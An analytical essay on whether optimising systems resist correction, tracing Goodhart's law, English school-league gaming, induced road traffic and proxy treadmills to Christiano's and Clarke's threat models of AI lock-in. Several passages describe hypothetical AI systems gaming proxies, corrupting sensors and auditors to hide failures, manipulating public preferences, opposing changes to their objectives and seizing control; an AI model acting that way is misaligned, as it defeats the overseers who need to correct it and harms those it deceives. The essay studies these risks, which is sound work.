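# Whether systems that optimise proxies can resist large-scale correction

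## What it means for a system to resist correction

Organisations that pursue measurable targets often find that doing so leads them away from what they wanted, and then try to correct course. Researchers in economics and public administration have long asked how well such corrections work and what can defeat them. In March 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the question to machine learning in *What failure looks like*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Christiano (2019) described a future in which machine learning makes it ever easier to reach goals that someone can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, but helps much less with goals that nobody can measure well, such as actually preventing crime. People would notice the damage and patch the targets for a while. Eventually, he wrote, large attempts at repair "are themselves opposed by the collective optimization of millions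 of optimizers".

A society can live with bad targets so long as it can change them. Christiano describes a society losing that ability, until people no longer have any real influence over where it goes. He expected this to happen without an obvious moment of disaster. People really would get richer for a while, and informed observers would disagree in good faith about whether anything had gone wrong. In the discussion under the essay, however, he said that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, replying there, doubted that a partial loss of control could last. He thought people with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to undo such things as Facebook's manipulative pursuit of clicks, while people who had lost the power to undo them would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

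Christiano's word "opposed" can mean two different things. The optimising systems might act to prevent the repair, or they might keep optimising their scores under whatever rule the repairer sets and undo the repair as a side effect. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, so the two need separate definitions.

### A school and its score

When officials judge a school by its test scores, they want educated pupils but can count only marks. The marks are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of the goal it should stand for. The school is an *optimiser*, which here means any person, organisation or AI system that selects its actions to raise a score. An optimiser need not act in bad faith. A head teacher is optimising when she moves her best staff to the examination classes, which may well help the pupils, and also when she drops music to make room for practice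 papers, which may well harm them.

Marks are informative at first because pupils who know more tend to score higher. *Goodhart's law* says that such a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, proposed it in a paper on British monetary policy that the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1975. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* quotes him as saying that any observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the school's case, the league table creates that pressure, and the regularity collapses when teachers find ways to raise marks without increasing what pupils know.

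A large real example comes from England. Ofsted's *Vocational qualifications, Progress 8 and gaming* (2018), a post by the national schools inspectorate, explains how Progress 8, a score for secondary schools, is calculated. A pupil's results at 16 go into three buckets. The first holds English and mathematics, which count double. The second holds the pupil's best three results from a set of academic subjects called the EBacc. The third, the open bucket, holds three further qualifications, which may be GCSEs (the standard examinations at that age) or others approved by the Department for Education. The pupil's total is then compared with the totals of pupils who had the same results at the end of primary school, so a school earns little credit merely for taking in strong pupils.

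One of the approved qualifications was the European Computer Driving Licence, or ECDL, a certificate in the use of common software. It counted for as much as a two-year GCSE, but the education magazine Tes reported critics' claims that a school could teach it in as little as three days. According to *Some MATs look to have been hit hard by the withdrawal* (2018), by the school-data research group FFT Education Datalab, entries rose sharply from 2015 and reached 150,000 in 2017, more than a quarter of all pupils taking GCSEs that year. The group also found that the points for ECDL were out of line with the same pupils' GCSE grades. Some of that gap may have been an error in the points from the beginning, rather than the effect of targeting a measure that Goodhart described. The score might have withstood one overvalued certificate, but pressure from the tables led schools to enter tens of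 thousands of pupils for it, which made the score a worse guide to what schools were teaching.

A *corrective intervention* is a change to a proxy, rule or system intended to bring results back towards the goal. In this case, the government removed ECDL from the list of qualifications that would count in the 2018 tables.

### Policy resistance

Sterman (2002), in *System Dynamics*, defines *policy resistance* roughly as the tendency of a system to respond to an intervention in ways that defeat it. System dynamics is a method of modelling systems whose parts act on one another over time. Jay Forrester pioneered it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s, drawing on control engineering.

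Road building is one of Sterman's examples. When a city adds lanes to relieve congestion, driving becomes quicker, so people make journeys they would have skipped, or move further out, and the new lanes fill. Sterman says such programmes have ended with more traffic, delay, sprawl and pollution than before. The planner thought only of the path from problem to decision to result, and overlooked how the result would change the situation in which other people decide. Those people, pursuing their own goals, react in ways that restore the balance the planner upset. Sterman attributes much of the trouble to how poorly people reason about such feedback.

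A system can meet his definition without anyone opposing the correction. Drivers can fill the new lanes without having any opinion of the road programme. Smokers who switch to low-nicotine cigarettes, another of his cases, draw harder and smoke more of them, so they take in more carcinogens. Where foresters put out every small fire, dead wood, which has no goals, builds up until it feeds a large one.

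This breadth suits Sterman's purpose, which is to teach managers and officials to expect a response. Christiano's claim needs a finer distinction, since a forest full of fuel and a tobacco company lobbying against a health warning could both come under the same heading. A few of Sterman's examples may not be cases of resistance at all, such as the collapse of the Georges Bank fishery, off the coast of North America, which territorial limits and fishing quotas failed to prevent. The fleets may have found ways round the quotas, or the quotas may simply have been too generous, in which case nothing resisted them.

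### Three ways a correction can fail

A correction can fail because it was a bad correction, because optimisers adapted to it, or because someone opposed it. Neither Christiano nor Sterman makes this distinction. This report uses it as a working way to sort evidence, and a single case may well involve more than one kind of failure.

Suppose the education department, alarmed by inflated scores, had removed a certificate that hardly any school used and left ECDL in place. This change would have failed because of its design, since it would have missed its goal even if no school had changed its behaviour in response.

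The department in fact picked the right certificate, but schools turned "in droves", as the newspaper Schools Week put it, to a different IT course at the same level. In *adaptation*, optimisers keep pursuing their scores under the new rule and so undo some or all of its effect, without aiming to defeat it. The head who fills the empty slot in the open bucket wants the points, and she would do the same if ECDL had dropped off the list through a clerical error. Her rivals have reason to copy her because Progress 8 is, as FFT Education Datalab points out, a zero-sum measure, so when one school's score rises, others must fall.

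*Opposition* requires someone who acts to prevent, weaken or reverse the correction. In the ECDL case, the obvious candidate is the company that delivered the certificate. Jess Staufenberg reported that its income fell from £29 million to £26 million in 2016–17, and that the company attributed this in its accounts to slower growth in the schools market. The company therefore had a stake in the outcome, but the loss of income does not show that it fought the decision. The school example would include opposition if the company had lobbied ministers to restore the certificate, or if a group of head teachers had gone to court to keep it in the tables.

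Motives are hard to observe, so it helps to have a test for opposition that does not depend on them. An action that benefits the actor only by weakening the correction is good evidence of opposition, whatever the actor says about it. Lobbying to bring back ECDL is an example, because it benefits a school only if the department reverses or softens its rule. An action that would be worth taking anyway, such as entering pupils for a substitute course, counts as adaptation unless other evidence suggests opposition. The test is imperfect because an organisation can adapt and oppose at the same time, and a school that has built its timetable around a certificate has an incentive to do both.

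Only adaptation and opposition count as resistance, because only they are responses to the correction. Of the two, only opposition requires an opponent with a stake in the outcome. A correction that failed because of its design reflects badly on its designer but is little evidence about the system. Unless someone tried to stop the reform, a case of a gamed target is evidence of adaptation at most, and does not prove that optimisers will fight their correctors.

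The remedies also differ, since a badly designed rule needs a better design. When optimisers adapt, the reformer has to foresee what they will do under the new rule, or block a whole class of moves at once, for instance by refusing full credit to any course that takes a few days to teach. Such foresight does little against an opponent with enough influence to have the rule withdrawn.

Christiano's conclusion might hold even if no system opposes correction. If millions of systems re-optimise after every reform, faster than people can devise the next one, then people have lost their influence. But if systems only adapt, reformers can try again with what they have learned, whereas successful opposition may end their power to try. The claim that AI systems will act to keep their targets in place is therefore stronger than the claim that they will adapt, and it needs separate evidence.

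### When a correction counts as defeated

A system has defeated a correction if, after the system has responded, the goal is no better served than it would have been without the correction. Gaming alone does not show this, because almost any rule change leads to some gaming.

Three quantities make this more exact. Let *B* be how well the goal would fare with no correction. Let *S* be how well it would fare if the correction took effect and everybody carried on as before, and let *A* be how well it fares once they have responded. The share of the intended gain that the response has wiped out is then

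(*S* − *A*) / (*S* − *B*)

A value of 0 means that there was no resistance. At 0.6 the reformer has kept two-fifths of the gain she hoped for, which is disappointing but still an improvement, and a society could lose that much of every reform and go on getting better. At 1 the system has cancelled the whole gain, and above 1 it has made matters worse than if nobody had intervened. The fraction is useful only where *S* is greater than *B*, because otherwise the correction was badly designed and offered no gain to lose. In practice, only *A* can be observed. *B* and *S* are estimates of things that did not happen, and arguments over whether a reform worked are very often arguments over these estimates.

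Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, found that driving in US cities increases in proportion to the length of interstate highway lanes, and concluded that more roads are unlikely to relieve congestion. If a city added 10 per cent to its lanes and people drove no more than before, each kilometre of lane would carry about 9 per cent less traffic. With 10 per cent more driving, each kilometre carries as much as before, so the fraction is 1. The extra driving comes from existing residents, commercial traffic and people moving in. None of these drivers has to want the programme to fail, so adaptation alone defeats it.

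Other readings of the evidence are more favourable to road building. The consultancies WSP and RAND Europe reviewed 25 papers from Europe and other developed countries for Britain's Department for Transport. They concluded that the traffic a new road generates will rarely cancel out its benefits, according to TransportXtra's *Induced traffic ‘doesn’t cancel out benefits of road-building’* (2018). The department later had the transport scholar Phil Goodwin re-examine the question in *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits* (2026). He found that extra capacity is still likely to bring extra traffic, which can erode the benefits over time, but he did not argue against road building, as Highways News' *DfT review finds new roads generate more traffic undermining congestion benefits* notes.

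These findings conflict less than they seem. Someone who makes a trip they would have avoided on the old road has gained something, even if the new road is just as crowded. The added lanes may have failed entirely if the goal was to reduce congestion, but they may have been worth the money if the goal was to increase the total benefit to travellers. Whether a correction has been defeated always depends on its goal, so a reformer who states the goal only after seeing the results can pick one that gives the verdict she wants.

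The removal of ECDL met partial resistance. Schools Week's *Progress 8 scores plummet at schools that used controversial ECDL qualification* reported that schools that had entered at least 90 per cent of their pupils for the certificate in 2017 averaged a Progress 8 score of 0.20 that year and −0.04 the year after. Where the share had been between 80 and 89 per cent, the average fell from 0.04 to −0.11. Those scores should have held up if the substitute course had fully replaced ECDL, so schools did adapt, but incompletely, at least in the first year. If the goal was a table that compares schools fairly, the correction probably did some good. The lower scores don't show whether pupils were any better educated, since a school could have replaced a three-day course with a serious subject or with another three-day course. A successor might also need two years to spread, as ECDL did when it went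 from a minor option to one taken by a quarter of all pupils.

FFT Education Datalab did not think the removal was much to celebrate. It thought it would be far better to draw attention to the pressures that lead schools to game the tables. Relieving those pressures would be a much larger correction than deleting one certificate from a list, and Christiano expected large corrections to fail.

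## The argument that repairing proxies becomes trial and error

Christiano's pessimism about large corrections comes from a claim about ordinary ones. At present, people repair a proxy by noticing that something has gone wrong, working out why, and changing the rule. He expects this method to fail once the systems are too complicated for anyone to work out why. People would then have to search for fixes by trial and error, much as optimisers search for points, and would need a score to judge which fixes worked.

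### Five premises

The first part of Christiano's essay is a narrative, but its argument comes down to five premises:

1. Goals that people can measure over short periods are easier to optimise than goals they cannot measure.
2. Machine learning widens that gap.
3. When a proxy fails, people notice and patch it, and for a while this works.
4. As the system grows more complex, patching becomes too hard for human reasoning and needs trial and error of its own.
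5. That trial and error also pursues something easy to measure, though perhaps over a longer period.

If all five hold, the process that repairs proxies depends on a proxy too. This would undermine *meta-level correction*, which changes how a society chooses its proxies and rules.

Christiano illustrates the first premise with a voter called Bob. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many pitches and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search it for whatever will sway him. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, given the society he hopes to live in, has no result she can count, so she has to understand the question. The premise is nearly true by definition, because trial and error needs a result that shows whether the trial succeeded, but the size of the gap between the two tasks is an empirical matter.

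The second premise is an empirical forecast, and it would be wrong if machine learning proved just as good at helping Bob think. The third premise is also empirical and has plenty of historical support, including the removal of ECDL.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which is also empirical: systems become more complicated faster than people, using whatever help they have, come to understand them. The essay asserts this more than it argues for it. Christiano gives a little more support in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. People who deploy an AI system today often have to understand the field they are putting it into, and he expects that work to be automated too. He also told Carl Shulman, in the discussion under the essay, that videos of what the systems were doing would still look fine to human raters after things had gone badly wrong. To see the problem,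 people would have to understand facts too complicated for them.

The fifth premise is only partly a matter of logic. A search does need feedback, but the feedback could come from people's considered judgement, gathered slowly, and a measure taken over ten years may be far better than a quarterly one. Being measurable does not make a target bad, so the conclusion needs the further assumption that the repairers' own measure will diverge from the goal when a powerful search optimises for it.

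### Reported crime at three levels

Christiano uses reported crime as an example of a proxy. Suppose a city has 10,000 burglaries a year, of which victims report 6,000, and it judges an automated policing system by the number of reports. The system makes the reporting form longer, which puts some victims off. Reports fall to 4,500 while burglaries stay at 10,000, so the proxy improves by 25 per cent. Donald Hobson, who proposed the trick with the forms in a comment on Christiano's essay, thought that people would quickly see through it.

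The city responds with a patch that fixes the length of the form and adds a household survey asking people about break-ins, including those they didn't report. An official could think of this in an afternoon. Suppose the system then finds fifty subtler ways to discourage reports. Most of them depend on how call handling, insurance rules and patrol routes interact, and no official can follow them. The city brings in a second system to generate patches and test them in different districts.

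The city then needs a rule for deciding which patches worked, and an obvious candidate is whether they narrow the gap between the survey and the police figures. A patch that persuades victims to report burglaries to the police will narrow the gap, but so will one that makes victims less willing to tell a survey interviewer about burglaries. The city could audit the survey, but if it has to find good audits by trial and error, it will also need a way to score the audits.

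The third level does not have to fail. If the survey is honest and the patching system cannot influence the answers, the gap is a good measure and trial and error will find good patches. Problems start when the system can influence the survey used to score its patches.

Hobson himself drew a fairly reassuring conclusion. People would have to catch and patch such a system many times before it found a method they could not see, and meanwhile they would learn how these systems fail and become slower to trust them. He expected the remaining mismatch of goals to be moderate, no worse than under modern capitalism. But he also imagined a traffic-light system that learns only from public anger. Nobody has told it that crashes are bad. It would cause several crashes that were clearly its fault, then learn to cause only those that people would blame on someone else, though he thought the operators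 would probably shut it down first. Patching of this kind removes the exploits that people can see and leaves the others, so a long record of successful patches is weak evidence that few exploits remain.

### Repairs that work until they stop

In 2021 Christiano set out the argument at greater length in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, speculative fiction about an economy in which machine learning does most of the work. Outer alignment is the problem of giving an AI system a training objective that matches what people want.

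The early failures in the story are easy to understand. An automated adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it has no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications that would reveal the loss. People fix these problems by penalising advisers for frauds discovered later, training on the corrected accounts, and also watching the city by satellite. Then they audit the auditors and install enough cameras that tampering with one would be visible on a hundred others.

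By ordinary standards these repairs succeed. People stop using sloppily trained systems that immediately cheat. The remaining systems treat early indicators as evidence about a longer-term goal, which includes making sure that nothing looks suspicious next year. But the economy is moving too fast for its owners to keep up. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and people can judge them only by results. When drones begin to steal and kidnap, governments introduce rules that trace each attack to somebody who must pay for it. These rules work, although no human understands how.

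For a time, watchdogs can still explain why a development is dangerous, and their warnings lead to real changes. Later, people can no longer tell true warnings from false ones. Some AI auditors report no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but cannot demonstrate it in terms a person would follow. Inspectors take a factory apart and find huge numbers of components whose purpose they cannot trace.

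In the end, machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, replace the training data with images of perfect news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Stopping or killing people is opposition, because it is meant to prevent them from putting things right. But the repairs have already lost their value by then, without anything having to oppose them. Christiano's explanation is a concrete case of the fifth premise. People can use their existing sensors to design new ones, but only by optimising something they can already measure. A real improvement requires a person to anticipate a danger, and people think far too slowly to keep up.

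Christiano does not offer the story as a forecast. In it, alignment is harder than he expects, society is more competent and the outcome is worse, each at about the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations. He also leaves out AI systems' own work on alignment, which he expects to be huge. He guesses that the passage from a slightly strange world to runaway technological change would take between 3 and 30 years, and he sets the story near the fast end. He would find a much slower passage significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. The story shows that the five premises fit together, but it cannot show that the fourth is true, and Christiano's remarks suggest that much depends on pace.

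### The proxy treadmill

Biologists and social scientists have described a similar race between repair and exploitation in systems without advanced AI. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) gathered cases from government, business, ecology and neuroscience and proposed a single mechanism behind them. In their terms, a "regulator" uses a proxy to reward or select "agents".

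In their account, two conditions together create a pressure towards failure. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, so that incentives or selection push it upwards, and the system must be complex enough to allow ways of raising the proxy that partly bypass the goal. These often seem easier for the agents, and a long enough search will find them.

French officials in Hanoi met both conditions in 1902, when they paid rat catchers for each corpse in the hope of preventing plague. The heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so the officials paid for tails instead, and opened the scheme to all residents at one cent a tail. People soon saw tailless rats in the city, perhaps because catchers had released them to breed. Some residents were also farming rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged. Paying for tails was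 a sensible response to the nuisance, but it also made the bounty easier to earn, because a catcher could now deliver a tail without killing the rat.

Pressure does not always make a proxy fail. John and colleagues use "proxy failure" for any divergence between proxy and goal, which is often only partial. Some proxies have such a close causal link to the goal that agents cannot fake them. Others lose a little accuracy, which the regulator can tolerate. John and colleagues think proxies probably diverge from goals more readily as a system becomes more complex, but they say nobody has rigorously tested this hypothesis. Christiano's argument relies on a very similar one.

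A *proxy treadmill* is a repeating cycle in which agents exploit a proxy, the regulator revises it, and the agents exploit the revision. Dakota McCoy, one of the article's four authors, and David Haig described it in 2020 using a case from pregnancy. A mother's body once used luteinising hormone as a sign that an early embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it, mothers came to require more, and embryos produced even more, in a form that lasts longer in the blood. McCoy and Haig found that the signals typically become unstable, increase in quantity, and grow more elaborate. Embryos do not intend to deceive, so a treadmill can run without any agent understanding what it is doing.

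Repeated repairs can still lead to progress. Throughout the twentieth century, drug companies evaded rules and regulators responded with new ones. The companies often succeeded, but medicines still became far safer than they were when people sold arsenic as a universal cure. One likely reason is that companies could not hide the evidence of poisoned patients for ever. Grade inflation produces no such evidence. When Princeton University tried to halt it alone, no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and the university eventually abandoned the policy.

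John and colleagues use the term "proxy cascade" for the way a higher level can discipline a lower one. A sales department that rewards staff for the number of telephone calls will get many short, useless calls. If this damages profits enough, the company may go bankrupt, so its managers have good reason to step in. But the discipline serves the highest-level measure, here profit, which may have little to do with customers' welfare. Christiano's fifth premise concerns that highest level. A society that repairs proxies by trial and error will get repairs about as good as its top measure, which no higher measure corrects. It might do better with several different measures. In their reply to commentators, John and colleagues take up a suggestion by Kurth-Nelson and colleagues that relying on a single global proxy promotes failure, while continually reappraising the objective helps to limit it.

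Harris (2024), in *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals*, compares three rates of change to work out when to expect a treadmill. Δ*p* is the rate at which the strength of an observer's preference for a signal adjusts, Δ*s* the rate at which the sender's investment in the signal rises, and Δ*m* the rate at which the cost of producing a little more of it falls. The outcome depends on the ratios Δ*p*/Δ*s* and Δ*m*/Δ*s*.

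If preferences adjust much faster than investment, and investment rises much faster than costs fall, observers drop inflated signals and costly signals can stay informative, though errors of perception can still start a treadmill. If costs fall faster than investment rises, cost no longer limits the signal, and even an expensive signal eventually inflates unless Δ*s* is low. If preferences adjust slowly, the treadmill also turns more slowly, because observers keep using signals that have lost much of their meaning.

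Harris had animal signals such as peacocks' tails in mind, and his framework still needs a full model, but it suggests a refinement of Christiano's account. Machine learning would find easier ways to raise a score, which increases Δ*m*, while the fourth premise is in effect that human revision, the equivalent of Δ*p*, falls behind. In Harris's framework, slow revision means fewer rounds of repair, and bad proxies stay in use. Such a society might look calm, and an observer who counted repairs could mistake their small number for success.

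People can also step off a treadmill by lowering the stakes attached to a proxy, without finding a better one. Economic models that John and colleagues review imply that an employer should attach weaker rewards to a measure that staff can distort, which helps to explain why so many firms pay fixed wages. FFT Education Datalab suggested the same type of remedy when it advised relieving the pressure on schools. This remedy does not require a search through thousands of patches, so the fourth and fifth premises do not count against it, but it does require someone with the authority to lower the stakes.

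### Dantzig's diet

A critic writing on LessWrong at the end of the 2010s thought that history was evidence against Christiano's view. In the late 1940s the American mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to solve linear optimisation problems, which involve finding the quantities that make a weighted total as large or as small as possible within fixed limits. Dantzig decided to use it to optimise his own diet, and took considerable trouble over the data. The answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Several more revisions also failed, and he settled for a common-sense diet.

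The method tends to produce lopsided answers. If a linear problem has a best solution, it ordinarily has one at a corner of the permitted region, and a corner uses no more foods than there are limits to satisfy. Removing one of those foods moves the answer to another corner, where it may be just as absurd. Dantzig was caught in a small cycle of such repairs, but he got out of it.

The critic thought people usually treat a new method this way. They try it on everything, soon notice where it does not solve the problem they care about, and stop using it there, rarely causing large-scale harm. People kept valuing love, honour and justice in the age of algorithms, although someone in 1950 might have feared they would forget these things because no one could compute them. They used computers mostly for problems they did want to solve.

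Dantzig could easily drop the diet because he read the answer before he ate anything. One commenter in the thread says that early algorithms in general gave recommendations people could ignore, whereas Christiano's systems act with some autonomy. Dantzig could also see immediately that nobody should drink 500 gallons of vinegar. He could return to his ordinary diet, which had not deteriorated while he experimented, and no rival was gaining an advantage by following the diet he rejected.

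A firm that tries out an AI scheduling tool can also go back to its old rota. Systems that an economy runs on are harder to reverse, because they have already acted by the time anyone reviews the result, and the staff who knew the old method may have left. Christiano's 2021 story also lacks a glaring absurdity, since the products sell and bank balances rise. In that story people can still shut the new factories for a time, but a country that did so alone would have to accept military irrelevance. One participant in the thread pictured the failed world as one where everybody leads a great life but has little control over the future, though none of the about six others they had discussed it with agreed. If that picture is right, daily life would give people little reason to attempt a repair.

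The same participant argued that Christiano's scenario applies only when AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent, and that history has hardly any precedent for this. This answers the diet example, but if past cases are too unlike the scenario to count against it, they cannot do much to support it either.

### Missing evidence and the choice of measurability

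The critic also saw no sign that Christiano's process had begun, although companies had already deployed a lot of machine learning, and asked how capable the systems would have to be before signs appeared. One participant replied that AI still had a very minor effect on the economy. The same participant saw worries about bias as an early sign, because nobody can measure the fairness of a classifier, a program that sorts people or things into categories. Another participant quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who held that social media algorithms raise clicks by making users more predictable. According to a note with the quotation, the AI researcher Yann LeCun had said that Facebook changed this some time before.

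Both examples bear on the argument's early premises. Unfair classifiers show that an important goal can be hard to measure, and if LeCun was right, Facebook's change was an ordinary patch made by people. Neither example shows that repairing proxies has moved beyond what human reasoning can handle. The critic's observation is also dated, because the lack of visible signs at the end of the 2010s is weak evidence about systems that companies have deployed since.

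The critic's remaining complaint was that Christiano had no good reason to single out measurability, because machine learning might advance unevenly in other ways. For instance, it does well where data are plentiful, so it might speed up microeconomics more than macroeconomics, where a country's GDP supplies at most a few hundred data points. If machine learning were bad at reasoning about causes, one could construct a disaster scenario from that too. A participant replied that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, would probably overcome the other weaknesses in time. The participant found shortage of data the most persuasive alternative, but thought it would matter less with systems that learn from unlabelled material. This person also expected AI systems to learn to do what people mean rather than what they measure, but thought that, of the expected advances, this was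 the most likely to fail.

That reply is a forecast, so it gives readers who doubt it no reason to change their minds. A better reason to treat measurability separately is that it affects whether people find out about a failure. When a model has too little data and predicts GDP badly, its users find out once the official figures arrive. A system with a bad proxy gets a high score, so its users find out only if somebody checks the goal in another way.

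## What could block a large correction

People who could no longer tell a good repair from a bad one would still have the cruder option of switching the systems off, or forbidding their use for important work, and living with a poorer economy. Christiano expected large attempts at repair to fail, but his main explanation was one sentence about millions of optimisers opposing them. Clarke (2020) tried to fill this gap in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*. In Christiano's story of measurable goals, AI systems do not directly cause human extinction, so the long-run damage depends on *lock-in*, a state of affairs that people can no longer reverse, even when they see that it is bad. Christiano had not made clear why people would fail to reverse the damage before it became permanent.

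Sam Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could block a correction in a world where AI does a very large share of the economy's work and nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Competition, lobbying and honest doubt would delay a correction. Dependence on the systems, and opposition from the systems themselves, could then make the delay permanent. Clarke was less sure how bad the result would be, with possibilities ranging from people slowly dying out, as some insects do now, to people living much better than today under proxies they had improved.

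### Five mechanisms

Short-term incentives can keep a harmful system in use even when many of its users have doubts about it. Clarke's example is crime-prediction software. American police departments use it despite its bias against people of colour because it is cheap and they have targets to meet on limited budgets. A chief who sees the problem and drops the software will probably report more crime, which would hurt her career. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who commented on the essay, was not sure that the example showed a mistake. He thought society might, on reflection, prefer less crime with a biased algorithm to more crime with biased people. Clarke accepted the point, but wanted the comparison to include the risk that the algorithm becomes entrenched.

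If some departments gave up the software and others gained by keeping it, the police chiefs who kept it would be adapting, even if they had no opinion of the reform. More often, such incentives stop anyone from attempting the correction, so there is nothing to resist.

In regulatory capture, people oppose the correction, and the AI systems' only role is to make money for someone. An executive whose profits depend on the systems has a reason to lobby against any rule that restrains them. Clarke gives the example of Facebook, which knew that its handling of user data and the spread of misinformation had caused problems in the 2016 presidential election. Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to introduce new rules.

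Ambiguous evidence could block a large correction even without adaptation or opposition. Defenders of the arrangement could cite excellent figures, because the systems would be optimising those figures, while a critic might have only a vague sense that life could be better. People who disagree about how serious a problem is will find it harder to act on it together, and some of those who hesitate may be right to.

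Clarke explains dependency with a thought experiment about electricity. Suppose researchers found that using it would eventually make the future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid, and some would try to discredit the study, but they would be very unlikely to give electricity up, because that would destabilise society and make conflict more likely. An economy run by AI would be similarly hard to give up, and people would also lose skills. Once AI did the work of most doctors and lawyers, countries would close most of their medical and law schools to save money.

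Dependency on the systems makes the correction itself worse, so it doesn't count as resistance either. If switching off the systems would cause a collapse, people who refuse to do it are rejecting a bad correction.

Finally, Clarke thought the AI systems themselves could hinder a correction in two ways. Systems with targets such as reported safety or life satisfaction might learn to raise them by altering what people notice and want, so that fewer people see any need for a correction. In the terms used here this is adaptation, because a system that keeps people content to raise its score would do so even if nobody was planning a reform. The systems might also oppose correction in the full sense, by acting to stop people from changing the systems' objectives. If a system has pushed up the public's reported sense of security, switching it off will probably bring the figure down, so a system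 that can foresee this has a reason to prevent it.

How much a system could do to block a large correction depends on how general it is. Clarke imagines an automated police service that aims to minimise complaints by the end of each day. It might offer better protection to people who do not complain, but it would not run a long advertising campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless, because the results would come too late. A more general system could divide reformers by drawing their attention to different issues, cut funding for research into better objectives, or undermine the leaders of the opposition.

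### Three precedents

Incentives, lobbying and ambiguity all delayed action on climate change. Generating companies that burn fossil fuels do better in the short term than those that stop. BP, Shell, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Total spent €251 million lobbying the European Union between 2010 and the time Clarke was writing. Scientists did not reach a consensus that human emissions were contributing to the warming until the 1990s. The delay lasted until some of the damage was irreversible, though Clarke notes that the irreversibility comes from the physics of the climate. The case is therefore good evidence that ordinary politics can delay a large correction for decades, but much weaker evidence about what would make a bad set of proxies permanent, since a proxy has no equivalent of carbon dioxide building up in the air.

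The agricultural revolution is a precedent for lock-in through incentives and dependency. Farming communities could grow larger than their foraging neighbours, which gave them military power. Clarke argues that farming made life worse on average for thousands of years, through epidemics in denser settlements, harder labour and a diet of fewer, starchier foods, though the evidence on malnutrition is disputed. After some generations a community could not have gone back, because foraging would not have fed so many people and few still knew how to do it. Farming became locked in without anyone having to resist a return to foraging. But it is hard to identify a correction that failed, because a return would have starved much of the population and it is doubtful that many farmers wanted one.

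New Zealand is the only one of the three cases in which someone fought to keep control. In 1769 Māori were the only people living there. By Clarke's account, each tribe had good reason to sell land to the British for guns and metal tools, because tribes without guns were devastated in the Musket Wars. Prices were very low. In 1848 the British bought over 30 per cent of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Trade made Māori better off at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. Once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements about how they would use the land, confiscated more land under an 1863 Act, and went to war with Māori.

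Shah thought this fit surprisingly well with how he would expect AI to take control, and the sequence of useful trade, growing dependence and then force is close to Christiano's story. But the British could plan years ahead, understood what land and soldiers would bring them, and had their own goals, so the precedent applies only to AI systems with similar abilities and aims.

Clarke called the historical evidence far from decisive and suggested looking for cases in which the mechanisms had failed to produce lock-in. In two such cases, Britain ended its slave trade despite the great expense, and governments destroyed most of the world's chemical weapons under international verification. Because Clarke chose the three precedents to illustrate the mechanisms, any estimate drawn only from them will be too pessimistic. But neither reform required a society to give up the system that fed it.

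Clarke expected AI to strengthen several of the mechanisms. Misinformation can do harm without fooling anybody, by distracting people who are trying to understand the problem. An economy would also, for the first time, run without needing most people's work. And the systems might be hard to inspect. Clarke compared them with CompStat, a management system that American police departments use to track crime and that affects officers' pay and promotion. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80 per cent, but officers told interviewers that the true fall was about 40 per cent. Investigators could check the figures by asking officers, but they might not be able to check an AI system in the same way.

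Shah disagreed because he considered machine-learning systems far easier to interpret than people. He thought that replacing people one by one need not make an organisation more opaque, although replacing a whole institution with a single system might. Another commenter pointed out that people can ask a newspaper editor why an article is on the front page but can't easily get such an answer from Facebook's algorithm. Clarke conceded that Christiano's scenario was probably closer to replacing individuals, but thought that competition might push organisations towards designs that are harder to understand.

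### Whether lock-in needs power-seeking

Shah agreed with most of Clarke's essay. He expected lock-in because of dependency and opposition, and thought the essay's other mechanisms were relevant but less important. A commenter on a later survey of AI dangers went further and rejected dependency as well.

This commenter objected that Clarke had shown why AI might be hard to remove, but not why *misaligned* AI would be hard to fix. An economy can depend completely on AI without being in long-term danger if people can still find and fix the AI's faults. Banning social media would be very difficult, but fixing misaligned AI is more like changing how a social media site works, as YouTube has already done with its recommendations. Similarly, societies that could not stop farming kept improving it.

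The commenter argued that incentives and ambiguity are old difficulties. If no AI system is gathering power, there is no reason for these difficulties to be much worse in a few hundred years, and people can keep trying. If lobbying lets the heads of AI companies permanently impose bad values on everyone, the fault lies with those people, and making their AI more obedient would not help. The remaining obstacle is opposition from the AI systems. A system that acts to stop people taking back influence is already *power-seeking*, which means acquiring resources or influence because they help with almost any goal. On this view, Christiano's slow failure is permanent only if it turns into the more familiar danger of AI that seizes control.

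According to a reply that a reader copied into the discussion under his essay, Christiano agreed that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in". He also thought AI might remain bad at helping with problems that give no quick feedback, such as improving government, but he considered this a missed opportunity, like a failing education system, rather than an existential risk in itself.

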